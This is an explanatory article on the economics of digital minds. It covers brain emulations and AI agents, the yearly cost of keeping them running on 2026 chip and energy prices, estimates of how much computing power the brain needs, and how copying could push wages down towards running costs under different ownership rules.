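# The Economics of Societies of Digital Minds: Labour, Wealth and Government When the Only Needs Are Computing Hardware, Energy and Maintenance

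## What a digital mind is and what it needs to exist

The economics of digital minds is the study of how work, pay, property and government would operate in a society where programs do most of the work. A digital mind is a program able to do the work of a person. It runs on computing hardware, electricity and repairs, and it needs no food, housing or childhood. Making a new one takes only a copy of the file and a spare set of chips, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories turn out hardware. Most of the questions in the field follow from this, including what happens to wages when employers can order more workers, who collects the income, and how a state would tax, protect or give a vote to someone who can become a thousand people overnight. These questions get stranger if the chip factories and power stations also come to run without human workers.

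Digital minds come in two kinds. One is the emulation, which engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it on a computer. No one has yet done this. The economist Robin Hanson used to call such a mind an "upload" and now calls it an "em". *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how to make one. Researchers first learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, changes its state in response to its neighbours. Then they take a real brain apart, record every unit and connection, and run a model of the whole. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Researchers don't need to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compared the job to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do knowing only the language the software uses.

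Engineers build an artificial agent, nowadays mostly by training a large neural network, rather than by copying a person. They give it a way to act through a computer or a robot body.

Either kind of digital mind can finish a job on its own, whereas a software tool needs a user. A spreadsheet helps an accountant work faster, but a digital mind given the goal of preparing the accounts works out the steps, deals with a missing invoice and delivers the finished accounts. The distinction is blurry in practice. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers it possible that specialised tools will do most mental work, with a fairly small number of agents overseeing them.

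### What each kind of worker needs

| | Human worker | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| To stay alive or running | Food, water, housing, medical care | Chips, electricity, cooling, a site with a grid connection |
| To stay in working order | Sleep, rest, time off | Repairs, and new chips every few years |
| To become able to work | Some twenty years of upbringing and schooling | One brain scan or training run, then copies |
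| Between jobs | All of the above | Storage for a file |

A digital mind runs on chips that need power and eventual replacement. Shiller estimates that top-of-the-line AI chips last five to eight years. Those on sale in 2024 and 2025 draw 700 to 1,000 watts each, excluding cooling. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a country short of energy and computing infrastructure cannot fully automate its economy just by adopting software. A mind's running cost at a given speed is its yearly bill for hardware, energy and maintenance. This cost depends heavily on how much compute (computing capacity, measured in operations per second) the mind requires.

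Emulations also need a connection to the world. Hanson expected that without one, an emulation would go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought crude eyes and fingers would be enough for it to write novels or do mathematics.

### Copying, storing and changing speed

The most important property of a digital mind is that it can be copied. A law firm that wants another experienced lawyer has to find one whom somebody else spent decades raising and training, but a copy of a digital lawyer can start work at once. If training the first digital lawyer costs $10 million, spreading that cost over a million copies brings it down to $10 each. Hanson also used the example of a lawyer, a contract lawyer who considers letting someone pay for a copy of her. She might agree even if the copy began life in debt for its own brain and body, provided that its fees could repay the loan. From this he argued that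 wages would fall a long way. All the copies descended from one original make up a copy family, whose members start out identical and become less alike as their experiences differ.

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated what copying does to a market of artificial agents. The agents bid for work on a gig platform and earned reputations, and one agent could take several jobs in the same round. When agents were allowed more jobs per round, more of the work went to those with the best reputations. When every job called for the same skill, a single agent could dominate the whole market. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one party has everything), was 0.70 with one skill in the market and 0.24 with sixty-four. The agents acted at random, so the concentration came from the set-up of the market rather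 than clever bidding.

Employers can avoid the cost of running a digital mind while it has no work by storing it as a file. A tax specialist needed only in April, for example, can be stored for the other eleven months. Stored copies also serve as backups. After an accident, the owner can load the latest copy into new hardware, and the mind loses only what it experienced after that copy was made. Hanson suggested that minds might go stale after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, in which case it would be worth keeping a copy from before the decline.

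A mind that runs twice as fast takes roughly twice the compute per second, so an employer could run one fast worker or two ordinary ones for about the same money. In *After Life*, the roboticist Moravec (1989) imagined that a person who had moved into a computer could turn up a control marked "speed" and think a thousand times faster. Much work would not benefit from extra speed. Hanson pointed out that early emulations would deal with human colleagues and with physical processes that run at human pace, so very fast hardware might not be worth its price until whole communities had sped up together.

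### Wages, capital and rent

The ordinary vocabulary of economics applies to digital minds, with one complication. In a simple example, an office charges $100 to review a contract and buys nothing from outside. Nine lawyers review 188 contracts a week, and ten review 200. The tenth lawyer's *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input, is 12 contracts a week, worth $1,200. The office gains by hiring the tenth lawyer at any weekly wage below $1,200. Its rivals gain in the same way, so competition between them pulls such lawyers' pay towards that amount.

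*Capital* means things people have made to produce other things, such as the office's computers. If the office borrows $10,000 to buy them and repays $10,500 a year later, the extra $500 is *interest*, the price of using someone else's money for that year. The office takes in $20,000 a week and pays its ten lawyers $1,200 each, or $12,000 in total, so the *labour share* of income is 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent, the *capital share*, goes to the owners of the assets.

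*Rent*, in the economist's sense, is income from owning something that nobody can produce more of. If twice as many firms want the plot beside the courthouse, its owner charges more, but nobody can add a second plot there. Doubling the demand for chips also raises their price, but only until new factories meet that demand.

A digital mind fits under both headings, capital and labour. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as something people own and accumulate like capital, while it does the tasks of labour. The law determines whether a mind's earnings go to an owner or to the mind itself, which would then pay its own running cost. If owned minds replaced the ten lawyers, the labour share would drop to zero, even though the office produced the same contracts at the same price. If those minds were then freed, their pay would count as wages again, less whatever they owed on their hardware.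 A collapse in the labour share in such a society would therefore reflect property law as well as technology.

### Where consciousness comes in

These calculations do not depend on whether a digital mind feels anything. An employer choosing between a person and a program compares their work and their cost. It is possible to predict even how an emulation would bargain without knowing whether it feels, because, as Hanson noted, an emulation that acts like the original brain must act as though it feels.

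Whether an owner may delete a stored copy, or run a million minds at the lowest upkeep that keeps them productive, does however depend on whether those minds can be harmed. A fair division of resources also depends on whether they have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. If some digital minds were like that, maximising total welfare would seem to require giving them all the resources. The argument does not apply to a program that has no experiences and no welfare of any other kind.

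Writers who care mainly about these moral questions define the term differently. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* counts an AI system as a digital mind if the evidence that it matters morally for its own sake is strong enough to warrant some consideration, even as a precaution. This definition leaves open whether the system really does matter morally, and the author puts the chance that AI systems of that sort are possible at about 70 per cent. Shiller instead scores systems on outward traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A superb AI contract reviewer with no personality and no goals beyond the next contract would score low on these traits but would still compete with every human contract reviewer.

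### Two scenarios that look similar

A human economy can use a great deal of AI without being a society of digital minds. Hanson's test is whether removing a substantial fraction of human labour would also reduce output by a substantial fraction. If it would, people are still the workers, however much machinery surrounds them, and most wealth still consists of their ability to earn. In a society of digital minds, the same cut would barely reduce output. By that test, the economy of 2026 is a human one.

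The other is a post-scarcity society, in which nothing has a price. Digital minds would not bring that about by themselves, because a chip running one mind is not available to run another, and somebody has to decide which mind gets it. Cheaper chips might not end this competition. Shiller suggests that research in fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could use virtually unlimited compute. Goods might become very cheap, but anyone with no income still couldn't buy them.

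### From Moravec to rented agents

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, from which he adapted *After Life*, brought the idea of minds as movable software to a wide audience. In the book's best-known passage, a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a new body. Moravec already described copying minds, backing them up and changing their speed. He was concerned with how people could avoid being left behind by their machines, and said little about who would pay for any of it. Hanson filled this gap in 1994 by discussing loans for hardware, competition among copies, taxes and the politics of the transition, and expanded this work into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016.

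As of late 2026, artificial agents owned by companies do paid work on rented chips. In November an opinion piece in the Chinese trade press, TMTPost's *Kimi开始"出租"数字员工* ("Kimi starts to rent out digital employees"), argued that AI firms are moving from selling computation to hiring out staff, at prices that customers compare with their payroll instead of their software budget. Agents can also spend money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, reports on FrontierML, a test that gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to buy computing time and data for a machine-learning task. The stronger agents reliably did better with more money, though the money was not their own. Shiller finds no existing systems that are true "free agents", meaning systems that pursue their own ends without an assigned role.

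There are early signs that AI agents are affecting hiring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) estimated US firms' exposure to AI agents from how closely their share prices moved with weekly agent use, then compared this with 34.8 million job postings. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11 per cent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 per cent over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, though the results were consistent with what firms disclosed about deploying AI. Slower growth in postings is also weaker evidence than direct observation of workers being replaced.

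People still build the data centres, run the chip plants and swap out the failed parts.

### How many there might be

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimated that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of the day, or billions running cheaper ones. They based the estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. Reaching those numbers could take longer if data centre construction is delayed.

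Shiller asks how many digital minds people will actually choose to run, and counts only systems with enough of the person-like traits. One method goes through possible uses (virtual friends, assistants, employees, characters in simulations) and guesses at adoption. The other starts from hardware:

$$N = \frac{C \times f}{c}$$

Here *C* is the world's total AI compute, *f* is the fraction of it that goes to digital minds, and *c* is the compute one mind needs.

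| Year | Uses, median | Uses, high (97.5th percentile) | Hardware, moderate | Hardware, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The moderate estimate of 2.3 billion digital minds in 2050 assumes a computing capacity of 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations a second, with 0.01 per cent of it used to run digital minds. It also assumes that each mind needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, which is what a small language model from 2023 needs to process 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second. If each mind instead needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, the total would fall to about 3 million. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Shiller treats the table as a guide to orders of magnitude at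 best.

Shiller nonetheless doubts that compute will be a hard limit. The hardware estimates reach billions of digital minds using only a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the world's AI compute, and chip makers have kept up with demand for half a century. Power also looks affordable, since one per cent of the world's electricity would cost less than $100 billion a year and the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by around 40 per cent annually. On this view, demand for digital minds will run out before compute or power does. For example, a virtual friend might be active for only six hours a week because its owner has time for about that much.

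That reasoning assumes that digital minds serve needs people already have, and it is much weaker for digital minds employed as workers. Shiller concedes that research, planning and similar economic uses could grow with no clear limit. An employer has no reason to stop at six hours a week, or at one worker per customer, as long as another copy earns more than it costs to run.

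## What it costs to keep a digital mind running

Whether another copy earns its keep depends on its running cost, which an owner can work out from a handful of prices:

$$R = n \times \left[\,p\,(i + d) + w\,h\,e + m\,\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of chips the mind occupies, and *p* is the price of each chip, including its share of the server. The owner pays interest on the purchase price at the rate *i*, and the chips lose a fraction *d* of their value each year. The electricity bill is the power draw including cooling (*w*), times the hours of use (*h*), times the price of electricity (*e*). The cost of maintenance is *m*.

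### Why falling prices make a chip dearer to own

Falling chip prices help later buyers but reduce the resale value of chips people already own. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and the price of equivalent chips halves every two years, the rate Hanson assumes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. After a year, an identical chip sells for about $21,200, so the owner has lost $8,800. Interest at 7 per cent adds $2,100, bringing the year's cost to $10,900. If chip prices had stayed the same, the owner would have paid only the interest plus whatever value the chip lost through wear.

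Hanson concludes from this that investors should buy a computer only if its yearly earnings cover its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which prices are falling. Otherwise they should wait. For next year's buyer, the same percentages apply to a price of $21,200, giving a yearly cost of about $7,700.

Old chips lose value mainly because new ones are better. In a data centre with a fixed grid connection, an old chip uses power that a more efficient new one could use to do more computing.

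### A worked example at 2026 prices

In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large American cloud company. In this model, the data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. For each kilowatt of equipment, that is $38,000 to build and $900 a year to operate. A large AI chip with its share of the server draws between one and two kilowatts.

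The model combines interest and loss of value in one fixed yearly payment, much like a mortgage. The payment is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 per cent for buildings, which last longer. With a total cost of $8,500 a year per kilowatt, these rates imply that about $24,000 of the initial $38,000 is spent on servers and networking.

The equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to its power use. Each kilowatt of capacity therefore uses 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760, or about 7,090, kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $591 at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

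| One kilowatt of equipment | Up front | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24,000 | $5,800 | 68% |
| Building, substation, cabling | $14,000 | $1,800 | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $590 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land, water | – | $310 | 4% |
| **Total** | **$38,000** | **$8,500** | |

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 7 per cent. The working life of the equipment affects it far more. Epoch AI finds that the yearly cost would be about $13,000 per kilowatt if servers lasted three years and $7,000 if they lasted seven.

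The cost of running a digital mind also depends on interest rates, which vary widely between borrowers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, pays 7 per cent on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 per cent. On servers with a five-year life, going from 7 to 15 per cent raises the yearly payment from 24 to 30 per cent of the price. The increase is about $1,300 per kilowatt, more than twice the whole electricity bill. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a guide from the chip-rental company CloudRift, assumes that a medium-sized firm pays 20 per cent for capital and the largest technology companies 5 to 10 per cent. The same mind can therefore cost noticeably more for a smaller firm to run.

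Chips also break. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips while training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Faulty chips or chip memory caused 220 of them, a rate equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips failing each year. Some of those chips probably needed only a restart. If the owner had to replace them all at full price, the bill could exceed $1,000 per kilowatt a year, so the $310 in the table seems realistic only while warranties cover most failures.

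### What chips rent for

A mind that owns no hardware has to rent it. In mid-October 2026 the H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, against a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, renting one chip around the clock costs $24,000 a year, two to three times the cost of owning similar capacity.

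Part of the difference arises because customers pay more for short commitments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected prices per megawatt of capacity. Customers who commit for three to six months pay about $40 million a year, while those who sign for five years pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year. The cheapest five-year deals are close to Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of building a gigawatt at about $50 billion rather than $38 billion, which would raise the yearly cost to around $11 million per megawatt and narrow the gap further. The rest of the difference is a premium for scarce chips, which will last only as long as the shortage.

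Rents have not followed the smooth decline in Hanson's model. The H100's hourly price did fall quickly at first, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, or by about a third a year, according to tracking by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. But Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Over the same period, prices for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose slightly, and those for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and sellers changes from month to month, so the trend is less precise than these medians suggest, but an assumption that every chip loses 30 per cent a year would have been wrong for most of them.

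Reports from the end of 2026 conflict on the market for renting AI chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. On December 4, however, *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026, "Key AI indicator not yet flashing red as GPU rental demand proves more resilient than expected"), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reported that rents were broadly stable. One index showed the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rising from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and about nine months of rent would repay the cost of a chip.

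### How much compute a mind needs

The number of chips is by far the most uncertain part of the formula. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision AI models use. A kilowatt of the newer equipment in Epoch AI's model can do very roughly the same. Published figures for the human brain range from about a tenth of that rate to a million billion times more, largely because they measure different things.

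One approach estimates how much compute it would take to do the brain's job by any method. Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion, as computer-vision programs can also do. He scaled up the compute those programs need to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations a second. This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina.

Other researchers count the signals passing between brain cells. The human cortex has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each one passes about one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes between one and a hundred operations, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Shiller uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of computation, uses a central value of 10¹⁶ and a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It treats the central value as a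 unit of measurement and does not claim that this much computing power would reproduce a mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher numbers. It assumes that neurons fire as often as their recovery time allows, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and that each firing takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations. The whole brain would then perform between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Real neurons fire far less often, so this estimate describes a peak that no brain reaches. A separate calculation in the paper, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸.

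The largest estimates of the computing power a digital mind needs come from modelling the brain's internal mechanisms. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simplified firing neurons, 10²² for the electrical behaviour inside the neurons, and up to 10³⁰ for interacting proteins. Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) lists the question among the field's main unsolved problems.

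The table applies the 2026 prices to these figures. It assumes that chips reach their rated speed, which they seldom do, so real costs would be higher.

| Operations a second | What it would run | Owned, per year | Rented, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹² | Small 2023 language model, 100 tokens a second | $12 | $34 |
| 2 × 10¹³ | Model using 100 billion parameters per token, same speed | $170 | $480 |
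| 10¹⁵ | Brain, Carlsmith's estimate | $8,500 | $24,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | Brain, middle of the signal-counting range | $85,000 | $240,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | Brain, top of the signal-counting range | $850,000 | $2.4 million |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | Brain, estimated from storage | $53 million | $150 million |
| 10²² | Brain, electrical behaviour inside neurons | $85 billion | $240 billion |

For an emulation, even these numbers may be too low, because they leave out memory. A mind needs enough chips to hold its contents as well as to process them, so *n* is the larger of the two requirements. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, or a thousand terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain would take 12,500 of them, although ten would be enough for 10¹⁶ operations a second. At about a kilowatt each, they would cost over $100 million a year. Zanichelli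 and colleagues likewise find that memory and the connections between chips, not processing power, now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains. Engineers building a machine for emulations would surely choose a different balance of parts, with slower and cheaper memory, because fast memory already makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

Today's AI models avoid most of this expense because hundreds of conversations can share a single copy of a model at once, and each needs extra memory only for its own context. Emulations copied from one person could also share a single copy at first, but each would need separate storage for every synapse that changed with experience.

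A language model also does an easier job than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Imitating a person's answers to familiar questions may take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reproduce the workings of their brain.

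Future artificial agents may also cost more or less to run than current models. A hard job may take an agent many attempts, with other agents checking the results, and each attempt adds to the cost. Better software lowers it. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. The heaviest business users slowed their spending the most. Cheap models had become good enough for much of their work. But the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic also lowered prices, so the fall in prices overstates how much less compute the work required.

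### Against human subsistence and a skilled wage

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year, adjusted for local prices. In the United States, the official poverty guideline for someone living alone was $15,650 in 2025. At 2026 ownership costs, an agent needing 2 × 10¹³ operations a second costs $170 a year to run, well below both thresholds. A mind at Carlsmith's estimate costs less than the American guideline but about eight times the World Bank line. A mind needing 10¹⁶ operations a second costs more than five times the American guideline, even ignoring the memory problem.

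*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* predicts that hardware for a digital mind will eventually cost far less than supporting a human brain and body. This is plausible, but for brain-sized minds, computing prices would have to fall for many years. If they fell by 30 per cent every year, a mind that costs $85,000 today would cost less than $1,095 after about twelve years.

Low energy use is harder to achieve. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would then use 1/120 as much energy as a person. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food, so if we count only food, each mind would have to run on less than one watt. Even the small 2023 language model uses slightly more than that, and a mind of 10¹⁶ operations a second uses about ten kilowatts.

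Employers compare hourly costs, and digital minds do better on that measure because they can work all 8,760 hours of the year. A contract lawyer paid $1,200 for a 40-hour week costs $30 an hour. A mind that needs 10¹⁶ operations a second costs $9.70 an hour on owned hardware, which is much cheaper than the lawyer, and $27.40 on rented H100s, which is slightly cheaper. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the mind costs $97 an hour on owned hardware and $274 on rented chips, so the lawyer is far cheaper. These figures assume that other work fills the chips whenever the mind is idle. If the chips stood unused outside a 40-hour week, each working hour would cost about four times as much.

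### Speed and storage

Running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the processing, but its memories take up the same space. At a fraction *s* of human speed, the yearly cost is therefore roughly

$$\text{cost} = M + s\,C$$

where *M* is the cost of memory and *C* the cost of processing at human speed. Suppose that *C* is $85,000 and *M* is $10,000. The mind costs $95,000 a year at human speed, $180,000 at double speed and $52,500 at half speed. At a hundredth of human speed it costs $10,850, and slowing down by half again saves only $425.

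A thousandfold speed-up may be possible. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Costs would rise roughly in line with speed until hardware neared its technical limits, after which each further gain would cost more than the last. An emulation spread across 12,500 H100s would be an exception because it would already have over a thousand times the processing power it needed. It could speed up at little extra cost until the connections between the chips limited its speed.

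A slow mind also saves money on memory if it can move to disks, which are too slow for a mind running at full speed. Hanson used this reasoning to estimate how slowly the slowest emulations would run. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that slowing down stops being worthwhile around the speed at which processing and memory cost the same. Hanson's middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

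On that estimate, processing at human speed costs ten billion times as much as memory. With the figures above of $85,000 for processing and $10,000 for memory, the two costs are equal at 12 per cent of human speed. Even if an emulation needs 10²² operations a second, with the same memory cost, they are equal at about one eight-millionth of human speed. Extremely slow emulations make economic sense only if memory becomes very cheap or brains turn out to need enormous amounts of processing.

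A mind that isn't running needs only storage. At $10 per terabyte per year, close to what cloud companies have charged for their slowest archives, storing a one-terabyte artificial agent costs $10 a year. Storing a thousand-terabyte emulation costs $10,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of running it but about nine times the annual income of a person at the World Bank's poverty line.

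### A mind that can afford storage but not running time

A self-owning emulation with $240,000 in savings, earning 5 per cent, would have an income of $12,000 a year. Storage would cost $10,000. The remaining $2,000 would pay for about nine days of thought a year at human speed, or for a whole year at one forty-second of human speed. Either way, it would get the same amount of experience. If it wants to work, the nine days are more useful, because at the slower speed a day's work would take six weeks and few clients would wait that long.

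If the emulation could earn $30 an hour, it would not be stuck in storage. Its processing costs $9.70 an hour, so a lender would pay to switch it on in return for a share of its fees. The minds that stay in storage are those whose work is worth less than the cost of the processing it requires, perhaps because newer minds do the same work on fewer chips. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that such competition could lead owners to erase outdated minds often and give the hardware to more productive ones.

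Waiting can help a mind with savings. If processing costs fall by 30 per cent a year, the $2,000 that buys nine days now will buy about fifty days a year in five years, and in just over ten years the emulation could run continuously. A mind that relies on its wages gains much less from waiting, because cheaper hardware also makes its competitors cheaper. A mind with neither savings nor work adds $10,000 a year to its debts while it is switched off and can do nothing to repay them. A stored artificial agent is much safer, since $1,000 would keep its one-terabyte file for a century.

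## Pay and the organisation of work when workers can be copied

A digital mind cannot go on working for less than its running cost. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that copying would push its pay down to roughly that level. He gives the example of a contract lawyer who is offered a copy of herself and does not care whether there are more people like her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them, so she only has to decide whether the copy's life would be worth living.

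Suppose 100,000 contract lawyers earn $60,000 a year each, and clients spend the same $6 billion a year however many lawyers share it. A copy costs $10,000 a year to run, and one of the lawyers thinks life is worth living with another $2,000 for pleasures, so she agrees to be copied. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until there are 500,000 lawyers earning $12,000 each.

Most emulations might refuse such an offer, but the few who accepted could supply the whole market. Pay would fall to about the lowest amount any of them would accept. The profession would have grown fivefold, with copies of one woman making up a large part of it, but many former contract lawyers would be out of work.

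Hanson later split pay into three parts, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

$$w = R + \frac{T}{N} + k$$

Here *R* is the running cost, *T* is the yearly cost of training a mind for the job, and *N* is the number of trained copies that share that cost. The last term, *k*, is whatever extra it takes to get two suppliers to compete for the same kind of work. Pay falls this far only on certain premises:

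1. Copying a trained mind is cheap.
2. Factories can quickly build more hardware.
3. Copies can do the work about as well as the people who do it now.
4. At least one mind, or its owner, accepts low pay.
5. No one can stop the copying.

### How well the premises hold

Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte artificial agent takes 80 seconds to copy and a thousand-terabyte emulation about 22 hours. Training costs far more than copying, but how much it adds to each copy's pay depends on how many copies share the cost, so unusual skills would stay expensive. If training contract lawyers costs $50 million a year and there are 500,000 copies, it adds $100 to each copy's pay. Training a specialist in an obscure area of tax law might cost only $1 million a year, but with 50 copies that adds $20,000 each.

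Whether copies can replace existing workers depends on the job. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack an ordinary body. He also thought a large family of copies would do badly in trades that depend on creativity, since its members think alike. This sameness might help in contract law, because a family that always delivers the same standard of work can build a single reputation. Copies new to an office would still need time to learn how it works, which people mostly do by watching their colleagues.

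Finding minds that accept low pay looks easy. Investors who lend money for copies would seek out capable people who value life even when it is hard, because they are the most likely to repay. After several rounds of copying, their attitudes would be the most common. Hanson expected these minds to drop spending that doesn't pay for itself. The lawyer's $2,000 of pleasures would survive only if they made her at least $2,000 more productive. He did not expect the minds to become as poor as possible, since a mind that gives up rest it needs will earn less. Low pay is even easier to arrange for owned artificial agents, because only the owner has to find the price acceptable.

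But pay falls towards running cost only when a second supplier, whether another family or another company's agent, enters the trade and undercuts the first. A family with no competitors in contract law could charge just under $60,000, run 100,000 copies and keep nearly $5 billion a year before training costs. Further copies would add to its hardware bill but not its revenue. Hanson saw that families might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices. Patents, licences and merger law would therefore have a large effect on *k*.

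Governments could also try to limit copying. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes called for strong regulation to slow the transition and for a guaranteed basic income. Hanson answered that the only way to keep emulations' pay far above the cost of creating them is to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. In the example, holding pay at $60,000 means forbidding the creation of 400,000 lawyers who would consider their lives worth living. Hanson also told io9 that the further a legal minimum wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly business people would run hidden copies of themselves, and that places with such laws would lose out to places without them.

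Hiding copies on that scale would be harder than Hanson suggested. At 2026 efficiency, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second draws about a kilowatt, so 400,000 secret lawyers would need 400 megawatts, as much as a good-sized city. Inspectors could find that from the electricity bill. If each lawyer needed only 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, the total would be about eight megawatts, and a few dozen copies of any mind would be easy to conceal. Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle to limiting copying, because one country's limit doesn't apply to data centres in another.

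### When hardware is slow to build

Hanson says his wage formula applies only "when we can make lots of em computers fast". If factories cannot keep up, minds have to compete for existing chips. Shulman (2010) describes the result in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. People make more copies as long as skilled emulations can earn more than their hardware costs to rent, which raises the rent and lowers wages until the two are equal.

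The table shows what happens to the contract lawyers during such a shortage, assuming that digital minds do all the work and that hardware for one mind costs $10,000 a year to own and run. It leaves out training and pleasures.

| Minds the hardware can support | Fees per mind | Rent above cost, per mind | Total gain to hardware owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $5 billion |
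| 200,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $4 billion |
| 400,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $2 billion |
| 600,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

With hardware for only 200,000 minds, a self-owning lawyer earns $30,000 and pays all of it in rent, so she is no better off than she would be earning $10,000. The gain goes to whoever owns the chips until new factories catch up with demand. The high H100 rents of October 2026 include this kind of scarcity premium.

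Workers in other trades want the same chips. If copies of a chemist can earn $40,000 on hardware that a lawyer uses to earn $30,000, some of the hardware will move to chemistry, and contract fees will rise until the two trades pay equally. During a shortage, pay settles at what the hardware could earn elsewhere, which may be far more than it cost to build.

### Owned and self-owning minds

All of this holds whether or not the lawyer owns herself. In Hanson's growth model, investors will pay for a new mind only if its earnings repay them. They can recover their money by owning the mind or by lending to it, and clients pay the same fee either way. When hardware is plentiful and suppliers compete, the fee only covers costs, leaving no surplus for an owner or a free mind. When hardware is scarce, its owners get the surplus.

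When a mind is scarce, ownership determines who receives the profit from its copies. Suppose a lawyer has a skill no rival can match for the next three years, and each of her copies can earn $40,000 on $10,000 of hardware. The remaining $30,000 per copy goes to her copy family if she owns herself, or to a company if it owns her. She might spend the money on leisure or a slower pace of work, while the company might pay it out to shareholders.

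The lowest acceptable pay can also differ between self-owning and owned minds. A self-owning mind may refuse to work for less than $12,000 because it wants more than upkeep, but an owner can send a mind to work for $10,000 regardless of what the mind wants. If both kinds compete in the same market, the owned minds set the wage. Hanson measures pay by work done rather than by the hour, so a self-owning mind that rests more than it needs to would have to make up the lost pay from another source.

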